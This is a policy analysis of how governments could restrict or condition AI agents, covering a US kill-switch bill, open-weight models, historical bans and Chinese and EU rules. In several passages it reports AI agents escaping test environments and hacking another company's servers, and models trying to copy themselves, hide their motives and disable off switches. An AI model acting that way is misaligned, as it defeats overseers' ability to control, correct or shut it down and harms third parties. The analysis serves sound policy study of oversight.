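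Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users' access, and suspend particular accounts or patterns of use. They would report serious incidents within 15 days. When writing the detailed rules, the Department of Homeland Security would consider graduated measures: slowing the model or limiting its computing power, disabling one capability, suspending the model, shutting it down, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. Having a backup or earlier version matters a great deal if a hospital or power company depends on the model.

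The department could order a shutdown or a milder measure once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include loss of control, interference with a shutdown, concealment from a monitoring system, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but a request for reconsideration wouldn't suspend the order.

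The maximum penalty of $20 million a day applies only to breaches of the emergency provisions, such as defying an order. A company that failed to build a working switch or report an incident would risk at most $2 million a day, which a supplier with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in every 21 minutes. Such a supplier might find it cheaper to neglect the switch than maintain it, and the government might not find out until it needed the switch.

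In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, the sponsors say their bill addresses both the June withdrawal and the Hugging Face hack. This is optimistic for the June case, in which people had got round a model's safeguards but no known harm had followed. The bill's closest definition covers a system that acts against its developer's instructions in a high-stakes setting, and a court might not accept that a few requests about faulty code qualify.

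The bill fits the July hack even less well, because it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and OpenAI's agents were in a test. The government could argue that an attack on another company's servers is no longer a test in a controlled environment, but the text doesn't settle this. Also, the bill covers technology that a company makes available to others, while the model behind most of the intrusion was internal. Both gaps would close if the bill covered models in internal use and the testing exclusion ended once a test reached outside systems.

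The bill also exempts companies that provide a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. Many small agent companies would fall below the revenue threshold, though an order to their model supplier would still affect them. TechTarget suggests that business customers should already ask in their contracts how a supplier could intervene.

Another objection is that a capable model might resist being switched off. Semafor points out that models have already tried to copy themselves elsewhere, hide their motives and disable an off switch. A supplier can still cut the power to its own machines, so concealment and copying are more serious dangers than a disabled switch. A model that copied its weights to someone else's computer would be as hard to recall as one its developer had published.

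### Models that nobody can recall

Some developers deliberately release open-weight models. Anyone can download such a model and run it on their own computer, and the developer cannot recall it, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Beyond the Binary* (2025). The developer could obey a shutdown order by deleting the files from its website, but existing copies would still work.

The AI Kill Switch Act is aimed at companies that offer access to a model, and publishing a model's weights is not obviously a "hosted service, or other similar mechanism". Officials revising the definitions would have to consider how developers release weights, so they could try to include publishers. But they would then be requiring publishers to shut down copies running on other people's computers, which publishers can't do.

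Suppose that 90% of all agent use runs on hosted models, and that the government orders every supplier to stop running agents on them. If half of this use moves to open-weight models on users' own machines, 45% of all agent use stops and 55% continues. In general, the order removes

h × (1 − s)

of all use, where h is the share that runs on hosted models and s the part of it that moves. Nobody has measured either number for an order like this. The table shows how far the result depends on them, with h fixed at 90%.

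| Situation | Hosted use that continues on open-weight models | Total use removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original case | 50% | 45% |
| Open-weight models are too weak for most of the work | 20% | 72% |
| Open-weight models have caught up | 80% | 18% |
| Businesses account for two-thirds of hosted use and move 10% of it; individuals move 70% | 30% | 63% |
| Half moves, but two-thirds of that needs a hosting company, which must also stop | 17% | 75% |

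The original case assumes that the government stops every hosted model at once. The June order stopped two models from one supplier, so customers didn't have to consider open-weight models.

#### The gap between models

A weaker model handicaps an agent more than a chatbot because an agent's errors accumulate across steps. If a model gets 99% of steps right and a single error ruins the task, it completes 67% of 40-step tasks. At 97.5% per step, it completes only 36%. In early 2026, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel put the best open-weight models about 15% behind closed ones in performance. With a gap that size, many users would probably stop using agents for long tasks and keep using them for short ones, such as drafting replies.

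But the gap keeps an order effective only for a time. Many Chinese models are open-weight, and if they stay no more than a year behind, as Amodei's estimate suggests, then a year after the order people could download models as good as those they lost. The order would still keep them from using the latest hosted models, but it would no longer stop them from running the kind of agents it was issued to stop.

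#### The cost of hardware

Small open-weight models need no special hardware. In November 2026 the programmer Willison (2026) ran one with 27 billion parameters on his laptop. Stored at four bits per parameter, a model that size takes up 13.5 gigabytes. A model with a trillion parameters would take up 500 gigabytes, far more than a laptop's memory, and would need about eight data-centre chips.

Eight chips cost $14,400 for 30 days at the assumed price of $2.50 an hour each. That is too much for the recruiter, but it would buy only 960 hosted agent tasks at the $15 per task estimated earlier. A company with a few hundred employees could easily need more tasks than that in 30 days.

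Renting chips also brings back a supplier the government can find. Many people who use open-weight models pay a hosting company to run them instead of downloading them. For this reason, Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that companies providing access are often the best point of control even for open models. In the last row of the table, extending the order to hosts raises the share of use removed from 45% to 75%. But the host would need to know which customers were running agents, and a customer who rents a bare machine may not tell it.

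#### Lawful suppliers for businesses

A large company is less likely than an individual to defy a ban, because auditors examine what it buys and its customers may demand that it obey the law. JPMorgan stopped its Hong Kong staff from using Claude just to comply with licensing terms. But these pressures keep businesses away from open-weight agents only if those agents are illegal too. After the June order, any company could lawfully switch to a downloaded model. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Palantir, an American defence contractor, encouraged its customers to do so.

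They also treat the release of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, as a response to the order because it came out the next day. The advertising may have been a response, but such a model takes far longer than a day to train. Their better evidence is from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, where Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% among the top models in 2026. Most of that rise can't have been a reaction to the June order, and OpenRouter's customers already switch models easily. But the figures do show that at least some users have a ready substitute.

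A government could also forbid open-weight models, but American law makes this difficult. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings leaves the federal government only a narrow path to regulating them. When some officials suggested restricting Chinese open models, AI companies and their allies campaigned against it. Tech Policy Press agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea but argues that open models should have to meet safety requirements before release. An American ban on publishing weights would also leave foreign models available, and Just Security expects that users around the world would build on Chinese ones instead.

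Frequent shutdown orders could speed up that change. A foreign company whose agents stop working because of a US government order will want a supplier that isn't subject to such orders. Politico cited a Reuters report in July that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked diplomats to push back on talk of an American "kill switch".

### Limits on chips and data centres

A government that limited computing power instead would do little to stop existing agents, even though every agent needs a computer. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips for months, but running the finished model for one user takes a few chips or a laptop. A ban on new chip sales would leave existing chips in place, and better software would let each one run more agents every year.

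The International Center for Law & Economics argues that chip restrictions get too much attention compared with cloud services, identity checks and monitoring. This is right for existing agents, because those are where someone can see what an agent is doing and refuse it access. It is less convincing for future models, because a developer without enough chips can't complete a large training run, however good its monitoring is. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) similarly thinks export controls can still work if they apply at the right points, but not once a developer has published the weights.

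*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Bernie Sanders's office, describes the most sweeping American proposal on computing power. The bill, proposed by Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would impose an immediate federal moratorium on AI data centers until national safeguards are in place. Those safeguards would have to ensure that AI is safe and effective, that workers share in the economic gains, and that AI doesn't raise electricity prices, harm communities or destroy the environment. The bill would also ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without comparable protections.

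A moratorium on building data centres would be much easier to enforce than a ban on agents, because a large data centre takes months to build, needs permits and a grid connection, and is visible from the road. Local authorities can enforce one too. More than 100 American communities had their own moratoria by March 2026, and New York's legislature passed a statewide one in June. But people mainly want these rules because of power bills and the effect on their neighbourhoods, and developers can build in another state.

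The federal version would slow the training of later models and might make hosted agents more expensive by limiting supply. It might also last a very long time, since the sponsors' summary includes no test for whether workers are sharing in the gains. But the recruiter's assistant would keep running in a data centre finished before the moratorium began.

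## What earlier bans on profitable technologies achieved

The restrictions that governments and scientists have placed on profitable technologies range from a treaty that ended most of a worldwide industry to a New York City law that few employers visibly follow. Their success depended partly on how many suppliers the rule had to reach, whether users had a lawful substitute, how visible violations were, and how much a violator gained. In Becker's inequality, few suppliers and visible violations raise p, the chance of being caught, while a good substitute lowers G, the gain from breaking the rule.

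### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Most refrigerators and car air conditioners once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), as did aerosol sprays and insulating foam. CFCs also destroy the ozone layer, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, governments at first agreed only to cut CFCs by half. They tightened the treaty in 1990 and 1992, and rich countries stopped almost all production by 1996 and poorer countries by 2010. Every member of the United Nations has joined the treaty, and the world has phased out about 98% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it covers.

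The Montreal Protocol had to restrict only a small number of large chemical companies. DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. The same companies could make the replacements, so a ban threatened their profits less than it first appeared to. But the replacements were not yet on sale when governments signed. Large-scale production of HFC-134a, which replaced CFCs in refrigerators and car air conditioners, began only around 1990. The factories were worth building because companies expected the ban.

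The Montreal Protocol used trade sanctions to discourage countries from staying out. Members may not buy CFCs from non-members or sell CFCs to them, so a country that refused to join would have lost most of its customers and suppliers. A fund helps poorer countries pay for the change. These rules left a country little to gain by continuing with CFCs while others stopped, and a pause on AI would need rules with the same effect.

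People still broke the rules where it was profitable. In the mid-1990s millions of older American cars needed CFC-12 for their air conditioners, and factories abroad could still legally make it. The United States taxed CFC-12 at $5.35 a pound in 1995, so a smuggler who brought in a 20-tonne container avoided about $236,000 in tax. The illegal trade was large for some years and shrank as the old cars wore out.

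A later, more serious violation came to light in 2018. Scientists led by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that emissions of CFC-11, which foam makers had used, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, since 2012, even though countries were reporting almost no production. The next year, researchers used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China. Some foam makers there had gone back to CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the lawful alternatives. China's government then cracked down, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level.

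Monitoring detected the CFC-11 violations, but it took about six years, even though the gas stays in the air for decades and several networks of stations measure it. An AI agent run in breach of a ban leaves no such trace, only a log on a private computer.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result inside bacteria. Some feared this could create a germ that spread cancer. On 26 July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes both types. The first would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would have put genes from cancer-causing or other animal viruses into DNA that could infect bacteria.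 The letter also called for an international meeting, which took place at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Participants there replaced the pause with safety procedures.

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the pause as "universally observed". Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so this can only mean that no breach became known. Even so, the pause contrasts sharply with the 2023 letter on AI, which no laboratory followed. Berg's group asked for much less, since its pause covered two types of experiment and lasted seven months. The scientists it held back most had also agreed to it, including Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who led the work on gene cloning and signed the group's letter.

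The pause didn't stop the competition to own the technique. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, recounts that Stanford filed for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's methods in November 1974, while the pause was in force. Some European scientists suspected that the Americans wanted a "closed shop", in which they would keep exploring their early results while everyone else waited. Filing a patent broke no promise, but Stanford's own staff recognised at the time that it made the university's advice to go slowly look self-interested.

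Compliance got worse once there was money to be made. In July 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued detailed rules. They were binding only on research the NIH funded, according to *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops*. By then Boyer had co-founded the company Genentech, and several groups were racing to clone the insulin gene. An observer who spent about three months in Boyer's laboratory wrote that among its young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

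One of the competing groups, at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the rules in early 1977. A researcher there used a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy, which the NIH had approved but not yet certified for use. Yi treats the initial use as a mistake. But the group learned of the breach on 4 February and kept working with the clones for weeks before destroying them. The university investigated only after a rumour spread.

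Genentech found a legal way around the NIH rules, which existed because a natural fragment of animal DNA might carry an unknown virus. Genentech's partners built the insulin gene artificially, so they knew everything in it, and the rules didn't apply. They had the gene working in bacteria by September 1978. The artificial gene also avoided the danger the rules were about. As with HFC-134a, the restriction gave a company a reason to develop a safer substitute.

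The NIH began to relax its rules in late 1978. New findings suggested that bacteria couldn't make much use of natural genes from higher organisms, which made the feared accidents seem less likely. Yi also considers political pressure for deregulation and private ownership important, so the science probably wasn't the only reason.

### Italy's block of ChatGPT

Italy came closer to banning an AI product on 30 March 2023, when its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Ten days earlier, a fault in ChatGPT had shown some users the titles of other people's conversations. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training its models on personal data.

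OpenAI itself blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Security Affairs' *Italy's Data Protection Authority temporarily blocks ChatGPT over privacy concerns* reproduces the notice that Italian users saw, which promised refunds to people who had bought a subscription in March. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, had only one supplier to deal with, and anyone in Italy could check that OpenAI had obeyed by opening the website.

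The block lasted about four weeks, until OpenAI restored the service on 28 April. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions, and OpenAI had to meet the first seven before the block could end. These included explaining how it used people's data, letting them object, and asking users their age. The other two, a plan for checking ages properly and a publicity campaign in the Italian media, had later deadlines. The Garante later accused OpenAI of never carrying out the campaign, though no court has decided whether that is true. The timing matters for anyone designing a conditional ban, because OpenAI had much less reason to hurry once the service was back.

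#### What developers did without it

After the order stopped OpenAI from serving Italians, they could still use ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, looked for signs that people did this. On Google's scale, where 100 is the peak of the period, Italian searches about VPNs were 52 points above the level estimated without the block on its first working day, and 21 points above it on average over the week. The number of people in Italy using hidden entry points to Tor, a network that disguises where its users are, rose by about 9%, while use of its ordinary entry points barely changed.

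These figures show that some people looked for a way around the ban, but not how many found one. Some who searched may never have logged in, and few people use Tor at all. Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily data on VPN use. They also point out that many companies forbid such tools on their machines and networks, so the evasion probably happened mostly on private devices at home. That fits the earlier estimates of what a shutdown order would achieve, which differed between businesses and individuals.

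They mainly studied how the block affected programmers' work. They compared GitHub users in Italy with users in Austria, France and Spain, more than 36,000 people in total, over the four working days before the block and the four after it. If activity changed only in Italy, the block was the likely cause. The block had no significant effect on how much code Italian users produced or on its quality. The only clear loss was that fewer of them closed "issues", the bug reports and requests that a project collects. On an average day 1.4% of users closed one, and the block lowered this by about 0.45 percentage points.

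In the first two working days, less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something, and projects accepted more of their changes. Perhaps ChatGPT had been giving them code with faults they couldn't recognise, or it may simply have distracted them.

An earlier version of the study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported a much more dramatic result, a fall in output of about 50% for two days. That figure counted only finished software released by users who listed an employer or other organisation. The 2024 paper replaces that version, covers over four times as many users and measures output more broadly, so opponents of bans should no longer cite the 50% figure.

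Even the newer result is weak evidence about agents. Programmers lost little by obeying the block, because ChatGPT was four months old and often got code wrong, and they could still use GitHub Copilot, a specialised coding tool. A company that now leaves whole projects to agents would lose far more, and would try harder to get round a block.

#### The fine that disappeared

In November 2024 the Garante, Italy's privacy regulator, fined OpenAI €15 million. A court in Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026 without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) explains that EU privacy law puts a company under the regulator of the country where it has its main European base. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary six days before the Italian order, and the Irish regulator took over responsibility in February 2024,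 nine months before the Garante issued the fine.

So Italy could suspend a service within days but, three years later, had not secured a lasting penalty. This is not unusual. PPC Land cites official data showing that only 1.3% of privacy cases across the European Economic Area ended in a fine between 2018 and 2023. Many of those cases were surely minor complaints, but a company estimating its chance of being penalized would still take the figure into account.

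### Ticket bots

The Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016 is a US law against software that acts in someone else's online shop, so it closely resembles a ban on shopping agents. Ticket sellers often limit how many seats one customer may buy. Brokers used automated programs to get round these limits, buy the best seats in bulk and resell them at a profit. National Law Review's *FTC Brings First BOTS Act Case Against Online Ticket Brokers* (2021) explains that the act forbids anyone to circumvent the technical measures that enforce such limits. It applies to public events at venues for more than 200 people.

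The federal government brought no cases for four years. In January 2021, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced the first three. According to the FTC, three New York brokers had used software to buy tens of thousands of tickets and made millions of dollars reselling them. The brokers agreed to a judgment of more than $31 million but had to pay only $3.7 million, about 12% of it, because they couldn't pay the full amount. Their ability to pay limited the penalty, as it would for the startup with $2 million in the bank.

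JD Supra's *Better Online Ticket Sales Act Compliance and Defense Lawyer* notes that, before the act existed, all of them had signed undertakings with New York's attorney general about their use of ticket bots. Those promises evidently hadn't deterred them.

Several things made the law weak. There are many brokers, and each can spread purchases over false names, credit cards and internet addresses. The ticket seller is best placed to notice bots, but it still makes a sale when a bot buys a seat. Brokers also have no lawful substitute for the software, because they use it to buy faster and in greater quantity than the rules allow. We can't calculate p without knowing how many violations there were, but three cases in more than four years suggest that it was very low.

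The White House has since ordered the FTC to enforce the BOTS Act vigorously. Nearly a decade after Congress passed the act, the agency faces a dispute over who is bound by ticket limits. KIG, a broker accused of using false email addresses and extra SIM cards, argues that the limits apply to individuals and not to companies. KIG says nearly every Fortune 500 company would be breaking the law under the FTC's reading, according to Relix's *FTC Targets Secondary Ticketing Industry for BOTS Act Violations*.

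### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software much like the recruiter's email assistant. The city passed it in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of each race and sex. If it picks 30% of men and 24% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 24/30, or 0.8. The employer must publish this ratio, but the law sets no minimum for it.

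That is a mild condition, but few employers have visibly met it. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that only nineteen audits linked to the law appeared in its first six months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, where the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

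The other 370 or so employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Some use no such tool, and others have decided that theirs isn't covered. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output replaces human judgement or outweighs every other factor, so an employer can avoid them by saying that a recruiter gives something else equal weight. The word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR allows a similar escape. Nobody outside the company can check this claim, or tell from a missing notice whether the employer has broken the law or has nothing to report.

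New York City enforced its AI hiring law weakly. In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement up to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the city's checks. The auditors re-examined 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, while the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The comptroller's summary, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the city had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose that they used AI.

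Penalties start at $500 for a first violation, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026). If the city catches 6% of the violations among companies it reviews, the expected first fine is about $30, much less than the cost of an independent audit. Fines rise for repeated violations, and some of the 17 possible violations might not have been upheld. But most employers will never be among the 32 companies reviewed, so their chance of being caught is even lower.

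The law also shows that a lawful substitute isn't enough to make employers comply. They could pay for an audit or have people screen the applications, but with so little chance of being caught, they had no financial reason to do either.

### Two readings of the record

Supporters of a ban on autonomous agents can point to CFCs, which were lucrative and had many uses. Producers warned for years that replacing them would be difficult and expensive, but developed replacements quickly once they knew a ban was coming. If the same happened with agents, a ban on full autonomy would push investment into agents that people can supervise, as the NIH rules pushed Genentech towards artificial genes.

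Sceptics reply that bans worked where there was a substitute, and that refrigerators using the substitute for CFCs kept food just as cold. The substitute for an unsupervised agent is a supervised one, which requires much of the labour that customers were paying to avoid. In this respect an autonomous agent is more like a ticket bot than a refrigerator, because a ban would remove the feature that customers value. The sceptics are right for now, though the difference would shrink if someone found a way to supervise agents in much less time.

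But the availability of substitutes doesn't explain every case. Biologists paused their research in 1974 without a substitute. New York's employers had two substitutes, and most didn't show that they had used either. The number of suppliers and the visibility of violations fit the results at least as well. OpenAI obeyed Italy's order within days because it was one company with a public website, while thousands of employers could ignore New York's law because outsiders couldn't see how they hired.

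Five cases aren't enough to establish which of the four factors matters most. They aren't a random sample, and including others, such as the successful ban on leaded petrol or the failed US ban on alcohol in the 1920s, would change the results. The factors also tend to occur together, since a few large suppliers are easier to watch than thousands of small ones. Two of the best-obeyed rules lasted only seven months and four weeks respectively, so they don't show whether companies would give up a profitable product permanently.

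Agents are also easier to distribute illegally than chemicals. A CFC smuggler needs a factory to keep producing and has to get every tonne past customs, whereas anyone can copy an open-weight model at almost no cost, and the copy is never used up. The Montreal Protocol is therefore a better precedent for controlling the companies that train or host frontier models than for controlling agents people have already downloaded.

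The table separates the DNA pause from the NIH rules that followed, because scientists obeyed them so differently.

| Rule | Suppliers or others bound | Lawful substitute | Visibility of violations | Gain from a violation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC phase-out, from 1987 | A few large chemical companies | Yes, within a few years | Good, but slow: the gas shows up in the air | Large for smugglers, smaller for foam makers | About 98% of the chemicals gone, despite smuggling and illegal production |
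| DNA pause, 1974–75 | A small number of laboratories | None, but the wait was short | Poor | Mainly scientific credit | No known breach |
| NIH rules, from 1976 | More laboratories, but not privately funded ones | Artificial genes | Poor: a rumour exposed the 1977 breach | A lead in the race for insulin | At least one breach; NIH relaxed the rules from late 1978 |
| Italy's ChatGPT block, 2023 | One company | Partial, such as Copilot | Excellent for OpenAI, poor for users | Small over four weeks | OpenAI obeyed within days; some users sought ways round; a court annulled the later fine |
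| BOTS Act, from 2016 | Many ticket brokers | None for buying in bulk | Poor, except to ticket sellers | Millions of dollars | No federal case for four years, then three |
| Local Law 144, from 2023 | Thousands of employers | An audited tool, or human screening | Very poor | The cost of an audit | 18 of 391 employers had posted an audit |

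## Rules that permit agents on conditions: registration, human approval and licences

New York's hiring law permits software like the recruiter's email assistant if an auditor has checked it. Governments in China, Europe, the United States and Singapore have adopted or proposed similar rules for AI agents. Under these rules, a company may sell or run an agent if it registers the agent, leaves certain decisions to a person, or obtains a licence.

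A conditional rule gives companies something to gain by complying, which a ban doesn't. It also makes more work for the authorities, who have to read the applications, test the agents and check whether the person supervising each agent is paying attention.

### China's three tiers of decisions

On 8 May 2026 China's internet regulator, planning agency and industry ministry issued the Implementation Opinions on intelligent agents, the country's first national policy specifically for them. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes a full translation. Item 6 distinguishes decisions that only the user may make, those the agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those it may make on its own. The user keeps the right to know about the agent's own decisions and has the final say over them.

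In the sales manager's case, only she might be allowed to pay for flights, while the agent might need her authorisation to forward an invoice and might archive newsletters on its own. This division is a guess, because the Opinions don't assign specific decisions to tiers. They call for clear boundaries but leave others to draw them. Until somebody does, an inspector can't show that an agent broke the rule by buying a ticket, and each company can set the boundaries to suit its product. The manager's final say also gives her little control over actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

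Under Item 11 of the Opinions, supervision depends on where an agent is used. In sensitive sectors and key industries, regulators decide where agents may operate and can require filing (giving the authority details of the product), testing and recalls. For entertainment and office work, the Opinions rely on companies to assess themselves, report information and follow industry rules. Geopolitechs expects the strictest treatment for agents in areas like finance, medicine, the courts and public security. An email assistant that rejects job applicants might count as office software in China, whereas the European Union's AI Act lists hiring as a high-risk use.

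The Opinions also promote agents in 19 fields, from scientific research to judicial work. In its *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, cites a national goal of more than 70% adoption of agents, smart devices and similar products by 2027. Chongqing's five-year AI plan, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), sets a target of more than 90% by 2030. Officials who must meet such targets have a reason to approve filings quickly and overlook violations.

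According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese experts think that an off switch and limits on computing power, spending and access are enough to control agents, and that American fears of catastrophe are overstated. Two months later, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment that was supposed to impose such limits. Limits may still be the right tool, but a regulator would have to test them before relying on them.

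### Whether the Chinese rules are binding

The Opinions are a policy document and don't bind companies as a law would. They contain no start date and no fines, and many of their items are requests for ministries to study, explore or encourage something. Xinhua, the state news agency, calls them guidelines in *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). Even the item on filing and recalls directs regulators to act "in accordance with laws, regulations", so a duty to file has to come from another rule.

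The Opinions still carry weight, since a state-owned bank, for example, is unlikely to ignore three ministries even without the threat of a fine. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* summarises the view of Wang Xinrui, a Chinese lawyer, that the Opinions are aimed at governments, public institutions, state-owned companies and the largest platforms, and that legislation will follow.

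The measures on humanlike AI services took effect on 15 July, and providers are liable if they don't comply, as Duball reports in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*. These measures led Doubao and Qwen to remove their user-made agents. Accounts that give the Opinions the same start date confuse them with these measures.

Older Chinese rules already apply to many agent companies. The law firm Reed Smith advises that a company offering an agent to customers or other outsiders will probably have to file both its algorithm and its generative AI service with the regulators. In practice, only companies with a presence in China can file. The maximum fine is 100,000 yuan, about $14,700. That alone would not deter a supplier that gained $1 million by skipping the filing, even if it were certain to be caught. The regulators can also order a shutdown of the service or revoke a business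 licence, and those powers are the main deterrent.

A filing duty needs an identifiable provider. Meng, in *Innovation & Regulation as Inseparable Objectives*, notes that users install agents like OpenClaw on their own machines, so the agent's developer isn't simply the provider of the model service it runs on. Employees also install such agents without approval, which may leave outsiders unable to tell who is responsible for them. Reed Smith recommends that employers keep their own register of approved agents, with a person responsible for each, and scan their networks for unapproved ones.

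### The November pact

On 4 November 2026, 20 Chinese organisations published a self-regulation pact for agents at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. A research institute under the industry ministry drafted it with Tencent, Alibaba, Huawei, Baidu, Xiaomi and others, according to 快科技's *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026), which presents the pact as a way to carry out the Opinions' section on self-regulation. The pact's eight measures cover trust, shared infrastructure, interoperability, security, governance, users' rights, industrial use and broad access. The security promises include assessing risks in advance, monitoring agents as they run, cutting them off when they behave abnormally and sharing information about risks, the reporter 崔 (2026) writes in *热点回应丨智能体安全互联有了自律公约*.

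The pact is not binding, as DoNews' *智能体自律公约发布，跨系统协作重视信任与安全* (2026) points out. Its founders agreed to oversight by industry associations and the public, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026). But the public can't read the companies' logs, and the industry associations represent the companies they are meant to oversee.

*智能互联网让智能体既“连得通”又“信得过”* (崔, 2026) describes a platform, also launched at the conference, that gives agents identity codes and lets other systems look them up. Registration could become valuable if agents refuse to connect with other companies' unregistered agents. Connections between different companies' agents are still in technical trials, so an agent company currently loses little by not registering.

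The industry ministry may have a stronger means of enforcement. On 6 November, 中新网's *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026) reported that the ministry would tighten network-access management for devices with agents. Phones already need a network-access permit before they go on sale in China. If the ministry made safe handling of agents a condition of that permit, a phone maker that ignored the condition could not legally sell its phones there.

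### How the EU's AI Act reaches agents

The EU wrote the AI Act before companies sold agents widely. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) find that the Act's definition of an AI system covers most agents, but that most of its duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is part of certain products that EU safety law already regulates, such as machinery, or if its provider intends it for one of eight listed areas, which include hiring. An agent that ranks job applicants would therefore generally qualify. An agent that works for a sales manager generally wouldn't, even if it can spend the company's money.

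Defining risk by intended use works badly for a general-purpose agent, because the same agent may sort both newsletters and job applicants. Its developer can say that it never intended the agent to sort applicants. The employer then has to notice that it is using an ordinary product for a high-risk purpose.

The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, keep technical records and design it so that a person can understand its limits, avoid trusting it too much, and stop it. Providers of hiring tools may assess their own compliance. In June 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Until December 2027, an applicant whom an agent rejects has to rely mainly on Article 22 of the GDPR.

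Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act makes three assumptions that don't hold for agents: that a system has clear boundaries when it goes on sale, that its risks then stay much the same, and that each company involved has a distinct role. Their example is a vending machine that Anthropic had its Claude model run in an office. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and promised to deliver products in person. Months later, an improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, and an inspector who had tested it only there would have approved it. But at the Wall Street Journal it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console.

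The Act also divides responsibility among the companies in an agent's supply chain, which depend on one another for information. It divides supervision between national market surveillance authorities and the AI Office, part of the European Commission. If the recruiter's assistant runs on another company's model, a national authority would normally supervise the assistant while the AI Office supervised the model. Gardhouse and colleagues add that industry helps write the detailed standards, which could weaken them, and that governments struggle to hire people with the necessary expertise. These are predictions based on the Act's design, and they can't be tested against enforcement records while the high-risk duties are on hold.

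### The Commission's first cases

The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models already apply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover. A voluntary code of practice explains how providers can comply. Gardhouse and colleagues find that providers have to do much more to prevent misuse of agents under the code than under the Act.

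The Commission may use these powers soon. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month, because their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other companies' systems. The Commission had reportedly asked both companies by mid-October how they test and contain their models.

Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover such tests because it exempts research, The Next Web reported. If they are right, the Commission can inspect the products that Europeans buy but not the laboratory work that led to the July hack. However, the exemption for testing before release doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that OpenAI's test became one when the agents reached Hugging Face's servers.

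### Registration in exchange for access

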